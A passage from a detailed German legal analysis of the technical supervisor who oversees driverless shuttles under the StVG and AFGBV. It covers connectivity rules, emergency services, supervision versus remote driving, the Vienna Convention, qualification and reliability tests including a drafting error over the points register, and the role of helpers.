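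Bitkom objected in February 2026 that "at any time" remains undefined. A vehicle can briefly lose its connection when a network fails or when the vehicle switches networks. According to the association, such interruptions occur regularly, do not impair safe operation, and cannot be ruled out completely even with robust technology. It fears that authorities could read the phrase so strictly that a keeper loses the approval over a temporary network failure. It proposes defining the requirement as met if the keeper guarantees continuous performance and suitable backup and fallback mechanisms.

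There is a safety reason for the strict wording. Nobody can predict the moment at which a supervisor will have to stop a vehicle. A link that works 99 percent of the time is still down for six minutes in a ten-hour day, and the passenger may report smoke during those six minutes. The vehicle will stop by itself if it notices that the link is gone, but until then it is driving without anyone who could intervene from outside. At 30 km/h, it covers about 17 meters in two seconds and 167 meters in 20. The strict wording also prevents a keeper from planning a route through a known dead zone and treating the gap as normal. (It has consequences for staffing at night and on weekends as well.)

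Bitkom is right that the text leaves a gap. The exception for unforeseeable circumstances does not fit a dropout that happens at the same network boundary every day, because the keeper can foresee it. But the risk of losing the approval seems smaller than Bitkom suggests. Section 10(1) no. 3 requires revocation when deactivation or release is *no longer guaranteed* during operation. This wording fits a lasting failure better than a two-second interruption. The StVG also specifies what vehicles must do when the link breaks, which would make little sense if every break made the whole service unlawful.

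A persistent problem can lead to revocation of the approval. The authority must revoke the approval if a ground for revocation exists, a rule the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr justified by saying that these grounds are particularly important for safety. The authority cannot instead suspend the approval under section 10(4), which covers only temporary changes to the road infrastructure. Before a ground for revocation arises, it can attach conditions to the approval, such as requiring a second mobile network.

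Bitkom's definition would solve the problem of short dropouts, but it contains no time limit. Every approved vehicle can bring itself to a stop, so a keeper could argue that a suitable fallback exists no matter how long the connection is lost. A maximum number of seconds would be clearer for both sides. The industry's timer model, with thresholds of 10 and 20 seconds, shows that such a limit is workable in principle, although the right number would depend on the vehicle's speed and the road.

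### Police and fire crews

Annex 1 no. 1.2 AFGBV requires driverless vehicles to recognize emergency vehicles and respond with a suitable maneuver. Annex 1 no. 7.2.2 describes technical measures that let emergency crews working on the vehicle after an accident shut down its autonomous functions safely and recognizably. This goes further than deactivation by the supervisor, after which the vehicle still drives itself to a stopping place. After a shutdown by the crew, the vehicle responds only to manual operation, which a firefighter needs to be sure of when cutting open a door.

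The ordinance also requires that crews continuously receive the necessary shutdown instructions in a suitable form. But it lists the shutdown among the "possible" measures in a manufacturer's safety concept, so it is less clear that every vehicle must have one.

There is less guidance for emergencies in which the vehicle has not crashed. Bitkom reports a lack of concrete rules for how crews at the scene should deal with the vehicle or its supervisor, often when danger is imminent. If a shuttle stopped in front of a burning house and blocked the fire engine, the supervisor could talk to the firefighters through the shuttle's loudspeaker, and section 14(3) would require the shuttle's removal without delay. But the AFGBV does not specify how the firefighters reach the supervisor, how quickly the supervisor must answer, or how the supervisor can check that a caller is from the fire brigade. Shutting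 down the driving function would not clear the road, because somebody would then have to move the shuttle by hand.

Bitkom recommends California's protocol for interaction with emergency crews as a model and stresses the need for real-time communication. A German rule would at least have to provide a direct line to the supervisor from the roadside. It should also settle whether the supervisor may move a vehicle at a fire officer's request, since the StVG provides for a release only after a signal from the vehicle.

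## Why the role is supervision and not remote driving

The supervisor can stop a shuttle or allow it to pass a parked van, but cannot steer the shuttle around it. In 2021, parliament could instead have let a person in the control room drive the shuttle using a screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Much of traffic law would then have applied almost unchanged, because the shuttle would still have had a driver.

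The federal government did not compare supervision with remote driving when it explained the supervisor's role, so its case for supervision has to be inferred from its remarks on other points. The Bundestag's transport committee questioned eight experts about the bill on 3 May 2021, and none of them compared the two models during the session either (*Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung*, 2021).

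### The vehicle does all the driving

The German government reasoned in its explanatory memorandum that nobody is driving while the autonomous function is running, so a human has in principle no means of controlling the vehicle. International rules nevertheless called for a responsible person who could deactivate the vehicle or approve maneuvers from outside. That person would not have to watch constantly and could in principle oversee several vehicles. The government did not mention radio delay, which an engineer might have cited first.

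Section 1d(1) StVG covers only vehicles that can drive without a driver, so the point that they have no driver is circular on its own. The substantive decision was to open regular service only to vehicles with this capability.

Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt described a less demanding option in the journal Recht Automobil Wirtschaft in September 2021. The SAE scale, updated that year, also allowed for a driverless vehicle at Level 3. This vehicle relies on a *remote fallback-ready user*, a person outside it who takes over all the steering in real time when the system asks, for example at an unexpected diversion. Such a vehicle might be easier to build, but its safety would depend on that person responding in time.

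German law does not accept this dependence. Section 3(8) of the AFGBV (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion*, 2022) requires the vehicle to detect other road users, predict their behavior, and brake or swerve accordingly. Its predictions must allow for a moving vehicle braking at up to ten meters per second squared. At that rate, a car traveling at 50 km/h stops in about 1.4 seconds, within ten meters. A person in a control room who first had to look up from another screen would react too late, so this reason is strong when it rests on the vehicle's abilities and not just on the definition.

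Leaving out the driver also had an advantage under EU law. The EU's 2018 type-approval regulation covers vehicles built to be driven, and the government argued that driverless shuttles might legally be something else, closer to robots. Germany would then be free to make its own rules for them. *Einzelfragen zur Regulierung des autonomen Fahrens* (2021), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), sets out this argument and notes that the Bundesrat agreed with it.

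A remote driver would have weakened the robot argument, because someone would have been driving the shuttle. The government did not make this connection, and for vehicles that resemble ordinary cars it could also fall back on the EU's exception for small series. This advantage of supervision may therefore have been only a welcome side effect.

### The Vienna Convention and the missing driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Germany, requires every moving vehicle to have a human driver (Article 8(1)) who has it under control (Articles 8(5) and 13(1)). According to Kleemann and Arzt, lawyers had regularly considered these provisions incompatible with automated driving.

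Declaring the supervisor the driver would have been the simplest way to satisfy Article 8(1), but the supervisor would then have needed control of the vehicle at all times. They would have had to watch the shuttle for the whole trip, and could hardly have turned to another vehicle or waited to be alerted.

To reconcile driverless operation with the convention, the Bundesregierung relied on a September 2018 resolution from the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the United Nations body that develops and interprets the convention. It read the resolution as allowing driverless operation if a person inside the vehicle, or at any distance outside it, can deactivate it, and if the system and its users meet the resolution's other recommendations. Section 1e(2) no. 8 StVG puts the deactivation condition into German law by letting the supervisor deactivate the vehicle at any time.

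This was a weak basis, because a resolution can guide how a treaty is read but cannot repeal its requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver. Kleemann and Arzt also pointed to an amendment of the convention itself, Article 8(5bis), under which systems that can be overridden or switched off are compatible with the duty of control, though it does not remove the requirement for a driver.

The resolution also explains only half of the supervisor's job, because it requires a person who can deactivate the vehicle but does not require that this person can release maneuvers. In the general part of its memorandum, the government even described the release as an option where the developer has implemented it. Peter Liggesmeyer, head of a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, gave the better reason for having a supervisor in a written statement for the hearing. He wrote that a vehicle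 that cannot resolve a situation by itself can only stop, usually at the roadside, and that people will not accept a service that does this often. He expected supervision and a limited operating area to avoid or at least reduce the problem.

The convention has since changed. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical and operating rules, but only in the territory where those rules apply. The article does not mention a supervisor, so Germany no longer needs one to stand in for the driver. The government created the role in 2021 to fit the convention, but that is a weak reason for keeping it today. The practical reason for releases is as strong as it was, at least until vehicles can judge such situations themselves.

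### No duty of constant monitoring

Unlike a remote driver, the technical supervisor does not have to watch the road for the whole trip. The German federal government called the supervisor's task an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check for the obvious. In German constitutional law, the term describes review in which a court intervenes only against obvious errors. For the supervisor, it means that the equipment has to make it obvious when they need to act.

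The supervisor must still be ready at any time to respond to a vehicle's request. Between requests, a supervisor may help another shuttle or write up the last stop, but must stay within earshot of the alarm. A keeper may have staff watch the camera images more closely, and during trials the law requires permanent monitoring.

Katharina Seifert of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) gave the committee some support for this rule without intending to. Seifert said that people recognize objects much better than automated systems do but get tired and sometimes inattentive, as 70 years of human factors research have shown. Seifert concluded that keepers would have to design the supervisor's workplace with great care. The same finding counts against a duty to watch hours of uneventful video, because the law would then rely on people for something they do badly.

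A weakness of this rule is that a vehicle sends no signal when it doesn't detect its own mistake. Liggesmeyer told the committee that small alterations to a traffic sign can cause recognition systems to misread it, even when a human would read it easily. Suppose a sticker makes a shuttle read a 30 km/h limit as 50. The shuttle would detect no problem and so would not alert the control room, and the supervisor has no duty to be watching. A remote driver would probably have read the sign correctly.

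Walter Eichendorf, president of the German Road Safety Council, argued that if supervisors cannot follow every vehicle continuously, somebody must still be able to see traffic violations so that the software can improve. He wanted the KBA to monitor vehicles in service continuously, using data about their surroundings. Jürgen Bönninger, who runs a company that supplies vehicle data for inspections, said the bill gave the vehicles none of the feedback that novice drivers get, first from an instructor and later from other road users, such as a cyclist who complains about being passed too closely.

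The AFGBV partly addresses this criticism. Section 5(2) requires the KBA to check regularly whether vehicles in traffic still meet the requirements and whether they create dangers. Because these checks are not continuous, the shuttle with the misread sign could drive too fast for weeks before one takes place. The case for not having the technical supervisor watch constantly therefore depends on how well the manufacturer and the KBA find errors that the vehicle misses.

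### Radio delay and larger fleets

Signal delay is a good engineering argument for supervision over remote driving, although the government did not make it. If a camera image takes a quarter of a second to reach the control room and a command takes as long to get back, a remotely driven vehicle at 50 km/h covers about seven meters in that half second, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A supervised shuttle waiting behind a van just leaves half a second later. The supervisor still has to allow for the age of the image, but does not have to steer with the delay.

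The difference is clearer when the connection fails. Responding to the bill's demand for a secure connection to the supervisor, Seifert warned the committee that there was as yet no reliable radio interface to build on, and that an attack could interrupt the connection even where the network was available. This objection applies more strongly to remote driving, because a remotely driven vehicle loses its driver as soon as the connection fails and depends on an automatic stop. A supervised shuttle is already driving itself and can bring itself to a safe stop. The Bundesregierung did want a second connection to remain if one failed.

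Supervision also limits what an intruder can do. At the hearing, Andreas Wagner, a member of the Bundestag for the Left Party, asked whether attackers could take control of driverless vehicles remotely and use them as weapons. The lawyer Stefan Hessel considered the risk from cyberattacks substantial. An attacker who takes over the supervisor's console cannot steer with it, because it can only release or specify maneuvers or stop the vehicle, and the vehicle must refuse a specified maneuver that endangers people. These limits offer no protection if the attacker has reached the driving software itself.

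Speakers in the committee repeatedly hoped that one person could supervise several vehicles. Martin Schmitz of the Association of German Transport Companies (VDV) feared that the bill would move a driver from the bus to the control room to accompany a single vehicle, and asked that one supervisor be allowed to look after several. The federal government had already allowed for this in its memorandum, provided the supervisor can perform the duties in each case. Any savings depend on how many vehicles each person supervises. Barbara Lenz of the DLR expected transit companies to need far fewer staff, while Wagner thought they would save little or nothing because other people would be working as supervisors.

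Remote drivers and supervisors could each serve a whole fleet if vehicles needed help only now and then, but a supervisor can spend less time on each request because the vehicle does the driving. A remote driver who takes a shuttle through a three-minute diversion is busy for all three minutes. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to assess the same diversion can turn to the next request while the shuttle drives through it.

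### Remote driving under its own rules

A person who moves a shuttle by remote control under Annex 1 no. 4 AFGBV, at walking pace and within six meters, is driving it. From that distance, the person can walk alongside the shuttle and see it and most of its surroundings without a camera or a mobile network.

None of these limits applies to the supervisor, who may release a maneuver from another town. The ministry kept one kind of control within six meters but set no distance for releases, which suggests it did not regard a release as a mild form of remote control. The annex is good evidence of how the ministry understood the roles in 2022, but weaker evidence of what parliament had in mind a year earlier, since parliament did not write the ordinance.

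Since December 2025, Germany has had a separate ordinance on remote driving, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (StVFernLV). It defines remote driving as driving in the legal sense, so the person steering remotely has a driver's duties. For example, a rental company could have an employee in an office drive an empty car to the next customer, and the car would need no autonomous driving function.

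| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The vehicle | The person, from outside the vehicle |
| Attention required | Ready to respond to signals; no constant monitoring | Constant attention to the road |
| Legal status | Not a driver | Driver |
| Vehicles per person | Several, if the supervisor can perform the duties for each | One at a time |

A remote driver replaces the person at the wheel of a vehicle that needs a driver, while a technical supervisor helps a vehicle that can drive without one. The new ordinance allows remote driving on public roads, so an objection to remote driving there no longer explains why Germany chose supervision in its 2021 law.

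### Is the supervisor a driver under another name?

Critics can cite the federal government's own memorandum to argue that the supervisor is rather like a driver. It divides the supervisor's duties into those that concern driving the vehicle ("die Fahrzeugführung betreffend") and those that do not. The main duties, releases and deactivation, are in the first group, and only contact with the passengers and measures to secure traffic are in the second.

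In criminal cases, the Federal Court of Justice has long treated people as drivers if they set a vehicle in motion under its own power, with sole or shared responsibility, or steer it at least in part. If a shuttle waiting behind a van moves off because the supervisor has released it, a prosecutor could argue that the supervisor set it in motion.

The StVG contains a better answer than the memorandum. Section 1d(1) describes the vehicle as performing the driving task without a driver, and this special rule should prevail over an older, general definition. In 2017, Parliament provided in section 1a(4) that a person who activates an *automated* driving function and uses it to control the vehicle is still the driver, even though they aren't steering. It included no such provision for the supervisor in 2021. The supervisor's duties can concern driving without amounting to driving, just as a person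 who directs a truck into a loading bay is not driving it.

Kleemann and Arzt found the new role surprising. Until then, German debate had treated remote control as a marginal topic, at most as a technology for a transitional period. They concluded that the law no longer met the basic requirement of traffic law that a natural person control the vehicle. They thought the supervisor was probably either a remote fallback-ready user or someone providing *remote assistance*, rather than a teleoperator.

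"Remote assistance" describes the German technical supervisor much better than "remote fallback-ready user". SAE uses "remote assistance" for help that a person gives from a distance when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle still does the driving. A remote fallback-ready user takes over the steering, so that term cannot be right. But the supervisor has more authority than the word "assistance" suggests, because the supervisor can withhold a release or deactivate the vehicle.

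Several critics also objected to the word "autonomous". Kleemann and Arzt would have preferred "fully automated", since SAE avoids "autonomous" even for Level 5. Bönninger considered the word misleading because only human beings live by laws they give themselves. The critics have a point here, because a vehicle that needs a person's approval before it drives around a parked van is not autonomous in any everyday sense. A different term would not change the supervisor's duties, however.

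Eichendorf made the more practical complaint that the bill clearly lacked a definition of the supervisor's tasks. The draft already listed four duties in section 1f(2), so this was overstated, but it was fair about their lack of detail. The committee rewrote the duty to release maneuvers later that month. Marion Jungbluth of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations raised a different inconsistency, that the person closest to the vehicle's operation would not be liable under the StVG because that person would not be its driver.

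### When a specified path becomes driving

The two roles are most alike when the supervisor specifies a maneuver. In the tarpaulin example, the supervisor might click on four points in the camera image to mark a way around the obstacle. The shuttle then calculates a path through the points, chooses its speed and brakes if a cyclist appears. This is still supervision, and it is very similar to SAE's example of remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle a new path around roadworks and the vehicle follows it by itself.

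If the supervisor instead watches the video and sends a new point every half second, and the shuttle always heads for the latest one, the shuttle's direction depends on a continuous stream of human corrections. The supervisor is then driving the shuttle remotely with a mouse, even though the screen looks much the same.

The StVG does not say where supervision ends and remote driving begins. In its memorandum, the Bundesregierung explained that "Steuerung" (control) of a vehicle can mean guiding its speed and direction. A workable test is therefore who adjusts speed and direction while the vehicle is moving. This test is consistent with the requirement that the vehicle check a specified maneuver and carry it out by itself. The vehicle's speed is irrelevant, so a supervisor who controlled it with a joystick would be a driver even at 5 km/h.

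Short commands are harder to classify. "Drive forward two meters" is a maneuver if the shuttle controls how it carries out the command and can reject it. Twenty such commands in a row, each correcting the last, come close to steering. A court would probably have to examine the whole sequence to determine whether the shuttle could have completed or rejected each step without the supervisor.

EU law makes the same distinction. Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, uses the term *remote intervention operator* for a person outside the vehicle who may, for instance, confirm a maneuver that the system proposes. The regulation expressly states that the operator does not drive and that the system continues to perform the driving task. The StVG has no such sentence, and German lawyers have argued over the point partly for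 that reason. The EU rules provide for an operator only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, whereas German law requires a supervisor for every vehicle in regular driverless service.

### One person in both roles

Sections 1d to 1l StVG do not prohibit a supervisor from also working as a remote driver. The person would have to meet the requirements for both jobs, and the vehicle and its operation would have to comply with both sets of rules. The combination could appeal to a keeper because, if a shuttle rejects every path around a tarpaulin, someone in the control room could start driving it sooner than a helper could reach it.

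One person cannot supervise a fleet and drive one of its vehicles remotely at the same time. If a supervisor responsible for five shuttles spends four minutes driving one of them through roadworks, nobody is ready to release a maneuver for the other four or deactivate them. If smoke fills one of those four cabins, the supervisor has to choose between helping its passengers and watching the road ahead of the shuttle under remote control. The keeper would need a second supervisor to take over the other four before the remote driving begins.

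The supervisor should also switch between supervising and remote driving only when the shuttle is stationary. A shuttle that is driving itself has no driver, and a remotely driven one does, so it must always be clear which applies. A supervisor who took control of a moving shuttle would be doing the job of a remote fallback-ready user, and the 2021 law avoided depending on such real-time takeovers. If the shuttle first stops and switches off its autonomous function, the remote driver can take over calmly, and the stored data can show who was driving at any moment. Afterwards, the shuttle should stop again before it resumes driving itself, and the supervisor should confirm that they are watching the other vehicles again.

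## Who may serve: degree, manufacturer training, driving license and reliability

A technical supervisor may have to decide whether a shuttle can cross into the oncoming lane, and a keeper may not give that job to just anyone. Section 14(1) of the AFGBV sets four tests, and a candidate has to pass all of them:

1. The candidate has a qualification in mechanical engineering, vehicle technology, electrical engineering, aerospace engineering or aircraft technology. It can be a German engineering diploma, a bachelor's or master's degree, or the title of state-certified technician.
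2. The candidate has successfully completed training on the vehicle with its manufacturer.
3. The candidate holds a valid driving license of the vehicle's class.
4. The candidate is reliable with regard to the supervisor's duties.

In trials, the on-site supervisor must be reliable with regard to technical developments in motor traffic, but section 16(3) does not list any degrees. Most services are still in trials, so authorities have probably had little practice applying section 14(1).

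### The engineering qualification

A state-certified technician (*staatlich geprüfter Techniker*) can meet the rule's education requirement without a university degree. Technicians have usually completed an apprenticeship, worked in the trade and then spent two years at a technical college, or longer if they studied part-time.

The list of subjects is much less flexible. It has no clause for comparable qualifications, so a graduate in mechatronics, which combines mechanical and electrical engineering, needs the authority to count the degree as one or the other. An authority could reasonably do so, but the text does not require it to. Section 14(1) does not mention foreign degrees either.

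More surprisingly, the supervisor needs no work experience. Someone who finished a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering last week has the right qualification without ever having worked with cars. The AFGBV is stricter with the people responsible for maintaining the vehicle. Under section 13(2), an engineer or technician in that role must work in the motor vehicle field and show at least three years of it. (The supervisor's helpers, who need no degree, must have three years of experience as well.)

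### Training by the manufacturer

The training has to cover the particular vehicle and take place with the company that built it. A supervisor who oversees shuttles from two manufacturers therefore has to take two courses.

The AFGBV does not set the training course's hours, syllabus or form of examination. The word "successfully" implies that a participant can fail, but the manufacturer decides what counts as failing. One manufacturer could teach for two days and another for six weeks, and both certificates would count. A manufacturer that wants to sell vehicles also has little reason to fail its customer's staff. Section 3 does not list the course among the things the KBA must examine before granting an operating permit.

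Supervisors have no express duty to take refresher training. Helpers must return to the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated faults, while the supervisor who directs them can rely on a course taken years ago. If a software update changes how the shuttle marks pedestrians in the camera image, the helpers will learn about it at their next annual course, but section 14 does not require the supervisor to attend.

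A keeper would be unwise to rely on this gap. Section 14(1) requires training on "the vehicle", and after a major update the old course no longer covers the vehicle on the road. The StVG also requires the keeper to ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, which is hard if that person misreads the screen. An express rule would still be better, because it is unclear how large a change must be before the old certificate is no longer enough.

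The training requirement also makes the keeper dependent on the manufacturer. Kellerhoff reported that the withdrawal of the manufacturer EasyMile from passenger transport played a decisive role in the closure of the shuttle services in Bad Birnbach and Monheim. A keeper that lost its manufacturer this way could continue with its existing supervisors, at least for a while, but would have nowhere to train a replacement.

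### A license for a vehicle that nobody drives

A supervisor does not drive but must hold the license that a driver of the vehicle would need. In its explanatory memorandum, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr gives the examples of class D1, the minibus license, for a vehicle carrying no more than 16 people, and class C1 for a goods vehicle of more than 3.5 and up to 7.5 tonnes. An ordinary car license, class B, is enough for a robotaxi with four or five seats.

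The ministry considered it essential that supervisors be qualified to handle vehicles of this kind. This is a sensible, if limited, reason. A person who has driven a bus knows how far its rear swings out in a turn and how standing passengers react to hard braking, and both matter when judging a path around a parked van. The license also allows the supervisor to take over the vehicle manually after a defect, which section 14(3) provides for.

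The rule requires the supervisor to hold a valid *Führerschein*, the license document, whereas the rule for helpers requires a valid *Fahrerlaubnis*, the legal permission to drive. Drivers who receive a one-month driving ban in Germany keep the permission but have to hand in the document. Under a strict reading, a supervisor with such a ban could not work for that month, even from a control room. The ministry probably did not intend to treat supervisors and helpers differently, but a cautious keeper would take the supervisor off the roster during the ban.

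The AFGBV requires no medical test for supervisors. Those who supervise larger vehicles face one indirectly, because they need a bus or truck license, which holders must renew every five years by showing that they are healthy and can see well. The supervisor of a robotaxi needs only a class B license and faces no such check. A taxi driver needs an additional license for carrying passengers, which also involves a health check. The ministry wrote that its requirements for supervisors go well beyond those for carrying passengers, which is true of technical education but not of health.

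### Reliability and the three points

In German administrative law, a person is reliable (*zuverlässig*) if their overall conduct suggests that they will do the work properly. Section 14(1) ties this to the supervisor's duties, so a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident should weigh more than one for tax evasion. The section does not list any offenses that rule a candidate out.

The authority judges reliability from three documents:

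- a criminal-record certificate of the type intended for authorities, which goes straight to the authority and not to the applicant;
- an extract from the driving-license register (*Fahrerlaubnisregister*), which records who holds which license;
- an extract from the driver-fitness register (*Fahreignungsregister*), which records traffic offenses and the penalty points for them.

It can ask for further information if it needs it, such as the judgment behind an entry.

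Section 14(1) also rules out any candidate with more than three points as unreliable, whatever the other documents show. Using a phone at the wheel usually adds one point, and driving through a light that has been red for more than a second usually adds two, so two such red lights would exclude a candidate. By comparison, drivers lose their license at eight points.

However, the sentence refers to the wrong register. It sets a limit of three points in the *driving-license* register, but that register contains no points, so the limit, read literally, excludes nobody.

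This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The interior committee of the Bundesrat proposed the sentence in May 2022 because the draft required candidates to submit an extract from the driver-fitness register but set no maximum number of points. It chose a maximum of three because the authorities send drivers a written warning once they have four. The committee clearly meant the register that contains the points, and the ministry copied the error into the ordinance.

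A court could correct the mistake by interpretation because the rule's purpose is clear. A rejected candidate would reply that a rule barring people from an occupation has to do so clearly in its text. Both arguments have merit, but the first seems stronger because no other reading gives the sentence any effect.

The authority may reject a candidate with four points even if the limit does not apply as intended. If the limit does apply, the candidate fails automatically. If it does not, the authority still has the driver-fitness extract and must decide whether the candidate is reliable. To reject the candidate, it has to explain why the offenses matter for this job. Four points for repeatedly using a phone at the wheel would be a good reason, and a stronger one than four points for badly secured loads, because a supervisor has to respond when the alarm sounds.

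The committee's own arguments for the limit were weak. It argued that supervisors must be able to understand a complex system and recognize faults and dangers, but a clean driving record is little evidence of those abilities. It also cited accompanied driving, in which a 17-year-old drives with an experienced adult who may have no more than one point when the young driver applies. The committee called for a comparable standard but set the limit at three points.

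### How the authority checks a supervisor

The keeper submits the three documents, including the supervisor's driving record, with the application for the operating area. For the degree and the manufacturer's training, section 8 initially requires only a declaration that the staffing conditions are met.

The authority should also ask for copies of the diploma and the training certificate, which takes one letter. Under section 9(1), it may approve the area only if the conditions are in fact fulfilled, and the ministry confirmed in its memorandum that the authority has to check them. Section 8(3) lets it request whatever else it needs for this check.

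When a keeper notifies the authority of a new supervisor, it must send the same documents for that person. The AFGBV requires notice, not permission, so a qualified supervisor can start work before the authority replies. The keeper bears the risk that the supervisor turns out not to be qualified. If a new supervisor starts on Monday and the authority finds five points in the extract on Friday, the vehicles that person oversaw have been running without a qualified supervisor since Monday.

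If a new supervisor turns out not to meet the requirements, the service need not end, even though the authority must revoke the approval when the staffing conditions are no longer met. The conditions are met again if the keeper takes the new supervisor off the roster at once and other qualified supervisors cover all the shifts. The problem is much more serious for a keeper with only one supervisor.

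Changes in a supervisor's own circumstances are harder to catch. The keeper has to report changes that affect the conditions for approval, but may not know if a supervisor loses their license for driving drunk on a weekend, because section 14 does not oblige supervisors to tell their employer. The authority may check at any time under section 9(6), but it has no duty to keep watching. The Bundesrat committees made this explicit by limiting revocation to cases in which the authority learns of a problem. They explained that an authority cannot monitor a service continuously and depends on information from others.

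A keeper can close most of this gap without a change in the law. An employment contract can require supervisors to report driving bans and new points, and the keeper can ask for a fresh extract every year.

### Four candidates for one job

Suppose a municipal transit company needs a supervisor for a driverless bus with 30 seats. The supervisor must have a class D license, the full bus license. Four people apply, all with clean records, and the company will pay for the manufacturer's course. Three of them have a class D license, but the fourth, a mechanical engineer, does not.

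| Candidate | Obstacle | Way to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer with a car license | No class D license | Obtain class D, or supervise vehicles that need only class B |
| Computer scientist | Subject not on the list | Obtain a qualification in a listed subject |
| Master car mechanic | A master's certificate does not count | Become a state-certified technician in a listed subject |
| Experienced bus dispatcher | No listed qualification | Become a state-certified technician in a listed subject |

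The company cannot appoint any of them yet. The mechanical engineer is closest to qualifying, because getting a bus license takes much less time than getting a degree. The engineer could supervise the company's robotaxis immediately after completing the manufacturer's course for those vehicles.

A computer scientist would not meet the degree requirement, even after ten years of writing software that recognizes pedestrians, the part of the vehicle most likely to need a supervisor's help. An electrical engineer who took the same machine vision courses would meet it, because only the subject of the degree counts.

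The rules are also inconsistent about master car mechanics. Section 13(2) accepts a master's certificate in the motor mechanic trade for people responsible for maintaining and inspecting the driverless bus, provided they also have the manufacturer's training and are reliable. A master mechanic could therefore be in charge of the full vehicle inspection due every 90 days, but could not decide whether the bus may drive around a parked van. This exclusion is hard to explain by level of education, because the German Qualifications Framework, which ranks qualifications from level 1 to level 8, places master craftspeople, state-certified technicians and bachelor's graduates together at level 6.

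The dispatcher's 20 years of calming passengers on broken-down buses do not count under section 14(1), nor does any knowledge of the town's difficult junctions. The dispatcher and the master mechanic could work as helpers under a qualified supervisor, as could the computer scientist with enough experience in the transport or vehicle sector.

A company could appoint a new aerospace graduate as technical supervisor straight after the manufacturer's course if the graduate had a bus license and a clean record.

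### Why the ministry wanted engineers

The 2021 Act left the detailed requirements for the people involved to an ordinance. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr sent its draft to the Bundesrat in February 2022 as paper 86/22. The draft already contained the four tests, with the same list of subjects as today.

The ministry gave two reasons for the high technical standard. Supervisors should be able to fully understand the complexity of the vehicle and its driving function, and how operating them affects safety in moving traffic. They should also be able to find sources of danger and error in the driving function through technical analysis and correct them.

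The second reason is partly at odds with the rest of the ordinance. Section 4(5) requires the KBA's approval before anyone uses a vehicle modified since it received its permit. A supervisor who found and corrected an error in the driving software could put the operating permit at risk. The supervisor's useful role is to notice the error, keep the vehicle out of service if necessary and tell the manufacturer.

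The Bundesrat's transport committee also saw no direct safety benefit in requiring the same high qualification of everyone who works on the supervisor's tasks. It observed that supervisors' options are limited when something goes wrong, because they are far from the vehicle and have no access to the programming of its driving function. It said bus drivers and control-room staff could do the work safely under a supervisor's guidance if the manufacturer trained them thoroughly, including with practical exercises.

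The committee also expected that operators of larger fleets would not find enough highly qualified staff, partly because they would compete for them with the technical services that test vehicles. The economic committee feared that some shuttle projects might fail because of staff shortages or personnel costs. Bitkom has also objected that the degree requirement narrows the pool of candidates.

Both committees used these arguments to lower the requirements for helpers, and the current ordinance follows the transport committee's version. Neither committee proposed changing the list of degrees for the supervisor. The interior committee even thought the requirements for supervisors did not go far enough, which led to the limit of three points. The resulting compromise keeps a fully qualified engineer or technician in charge but lets people without a degree do much of the work.

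The ministry may not have expected a shortage because it was planning for a small start. When it calculated its fees, it assumed that the KBA would grant about five operating permits and five trial permits a year. One permit can cover a whole series of vehicles, so this does not limit the number of shuttles, but it suggests that the ministry was not thinking of large fleets in every city.

The degree suits some of the supervisor's tasks better than others. An engineering background helps when a supervisor has to investigate why a vehicle stopped or whether a false alarm that recurs every morning points to a faulty sensor. It helps much less with deciding whether to release a maneuver, which requires judging the speed of an oncoming car or guessing whether a delivery driver is about to open a door. A dispatcher is probably better at that than an aerospace graduate. The driving license is the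 only requirement in Section 14(1) that tests this kind of judgment.

The list of subjects is the weakest part of the rule. It includes aircraft technology but leaves out computer science, which makes little sense if supervisors should be able to analyze errors in a driving function that consists largely of software. The ministry did not explain the selection in its memorandum. Adding computer science would serve the ministry's stated purpose and widen the pool of candidates.

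The license requirement strengthens the objection about recruitment. Many people in Germany have an engineering qualification or a bus license, but presumably few have both. A transit company with driverless buses will therefore often have to pay for an engineer's bus license or for a driver's years at a technical college. The shortage should be milder for robotaxis that need only a car license.

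Critics who want to abolish the degree requirement would need to replace it. A good candidate is the practical test with simulated faults, which the ordinance already requires helpers to pass. If supervisors had to pass it too, the authority would know that they can handle a stopped vehicle, which a degree doesn't show. The degree could then remain as one of several ways to qualify.

### Proposals in 2026

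The amending Act of May 2026 did not change the four tests or correct the name of the register.

The Bundesrat's resolution of 20 November 2026 on larger model regions is a political request and does not change the ordinance's tests. Lower Saxony and Saarland proposed the resolution, which according to Kellerhoff also calls for funding to focus more on regular operation. It could still make the staffing problem more urgent, because services that move from trials to regular operation have to meet section 14(1) in full.

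In spring 2026 the conference of transport ministers asked the federal government to develop funding models with the states for vehicles, infrastructure, operation and control rooms. The heads of government of the eastern German states referred to this request in a decision that supports the move to regular operation. Such funding could help a small transit company pay an engineer's salary, but it would not allow the company to appoint its dispatcher as technical supervisor.

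Changing the test would be fairly simple. The ministry can amend the ordinance with the consent of the Bundesrat, or parliament can do so by an Act, as it did in May. Until one of them does, the 2022 rules on who may be a supervisor continue to apply.

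## Helpers, and whether a company could hold the role

A bus dispatcher without an engineering degree cannot be a technical supervisor, but can do most of a supervisor's daily work as a helper. Section 14(2) of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV) allows supervisors to use other suitable people to fulfill their duties if the keeper consents.

### What a helper needs

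Helpers must be natural persons, so neither a call center company nor a program that releases maneuvers automatically could be one. They don't need a degree, but they have to meet three requirements:

1. They have at least three years of professional experience in transport or the motor vehicle sector.
2. The manufacturer trains them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in significant changes to it or its driving function. The training ends with a practical test in which they have to deal with simulated faults.
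3. If they release maneuvers or drive manually, they hold a valid license for the vehicle's class.

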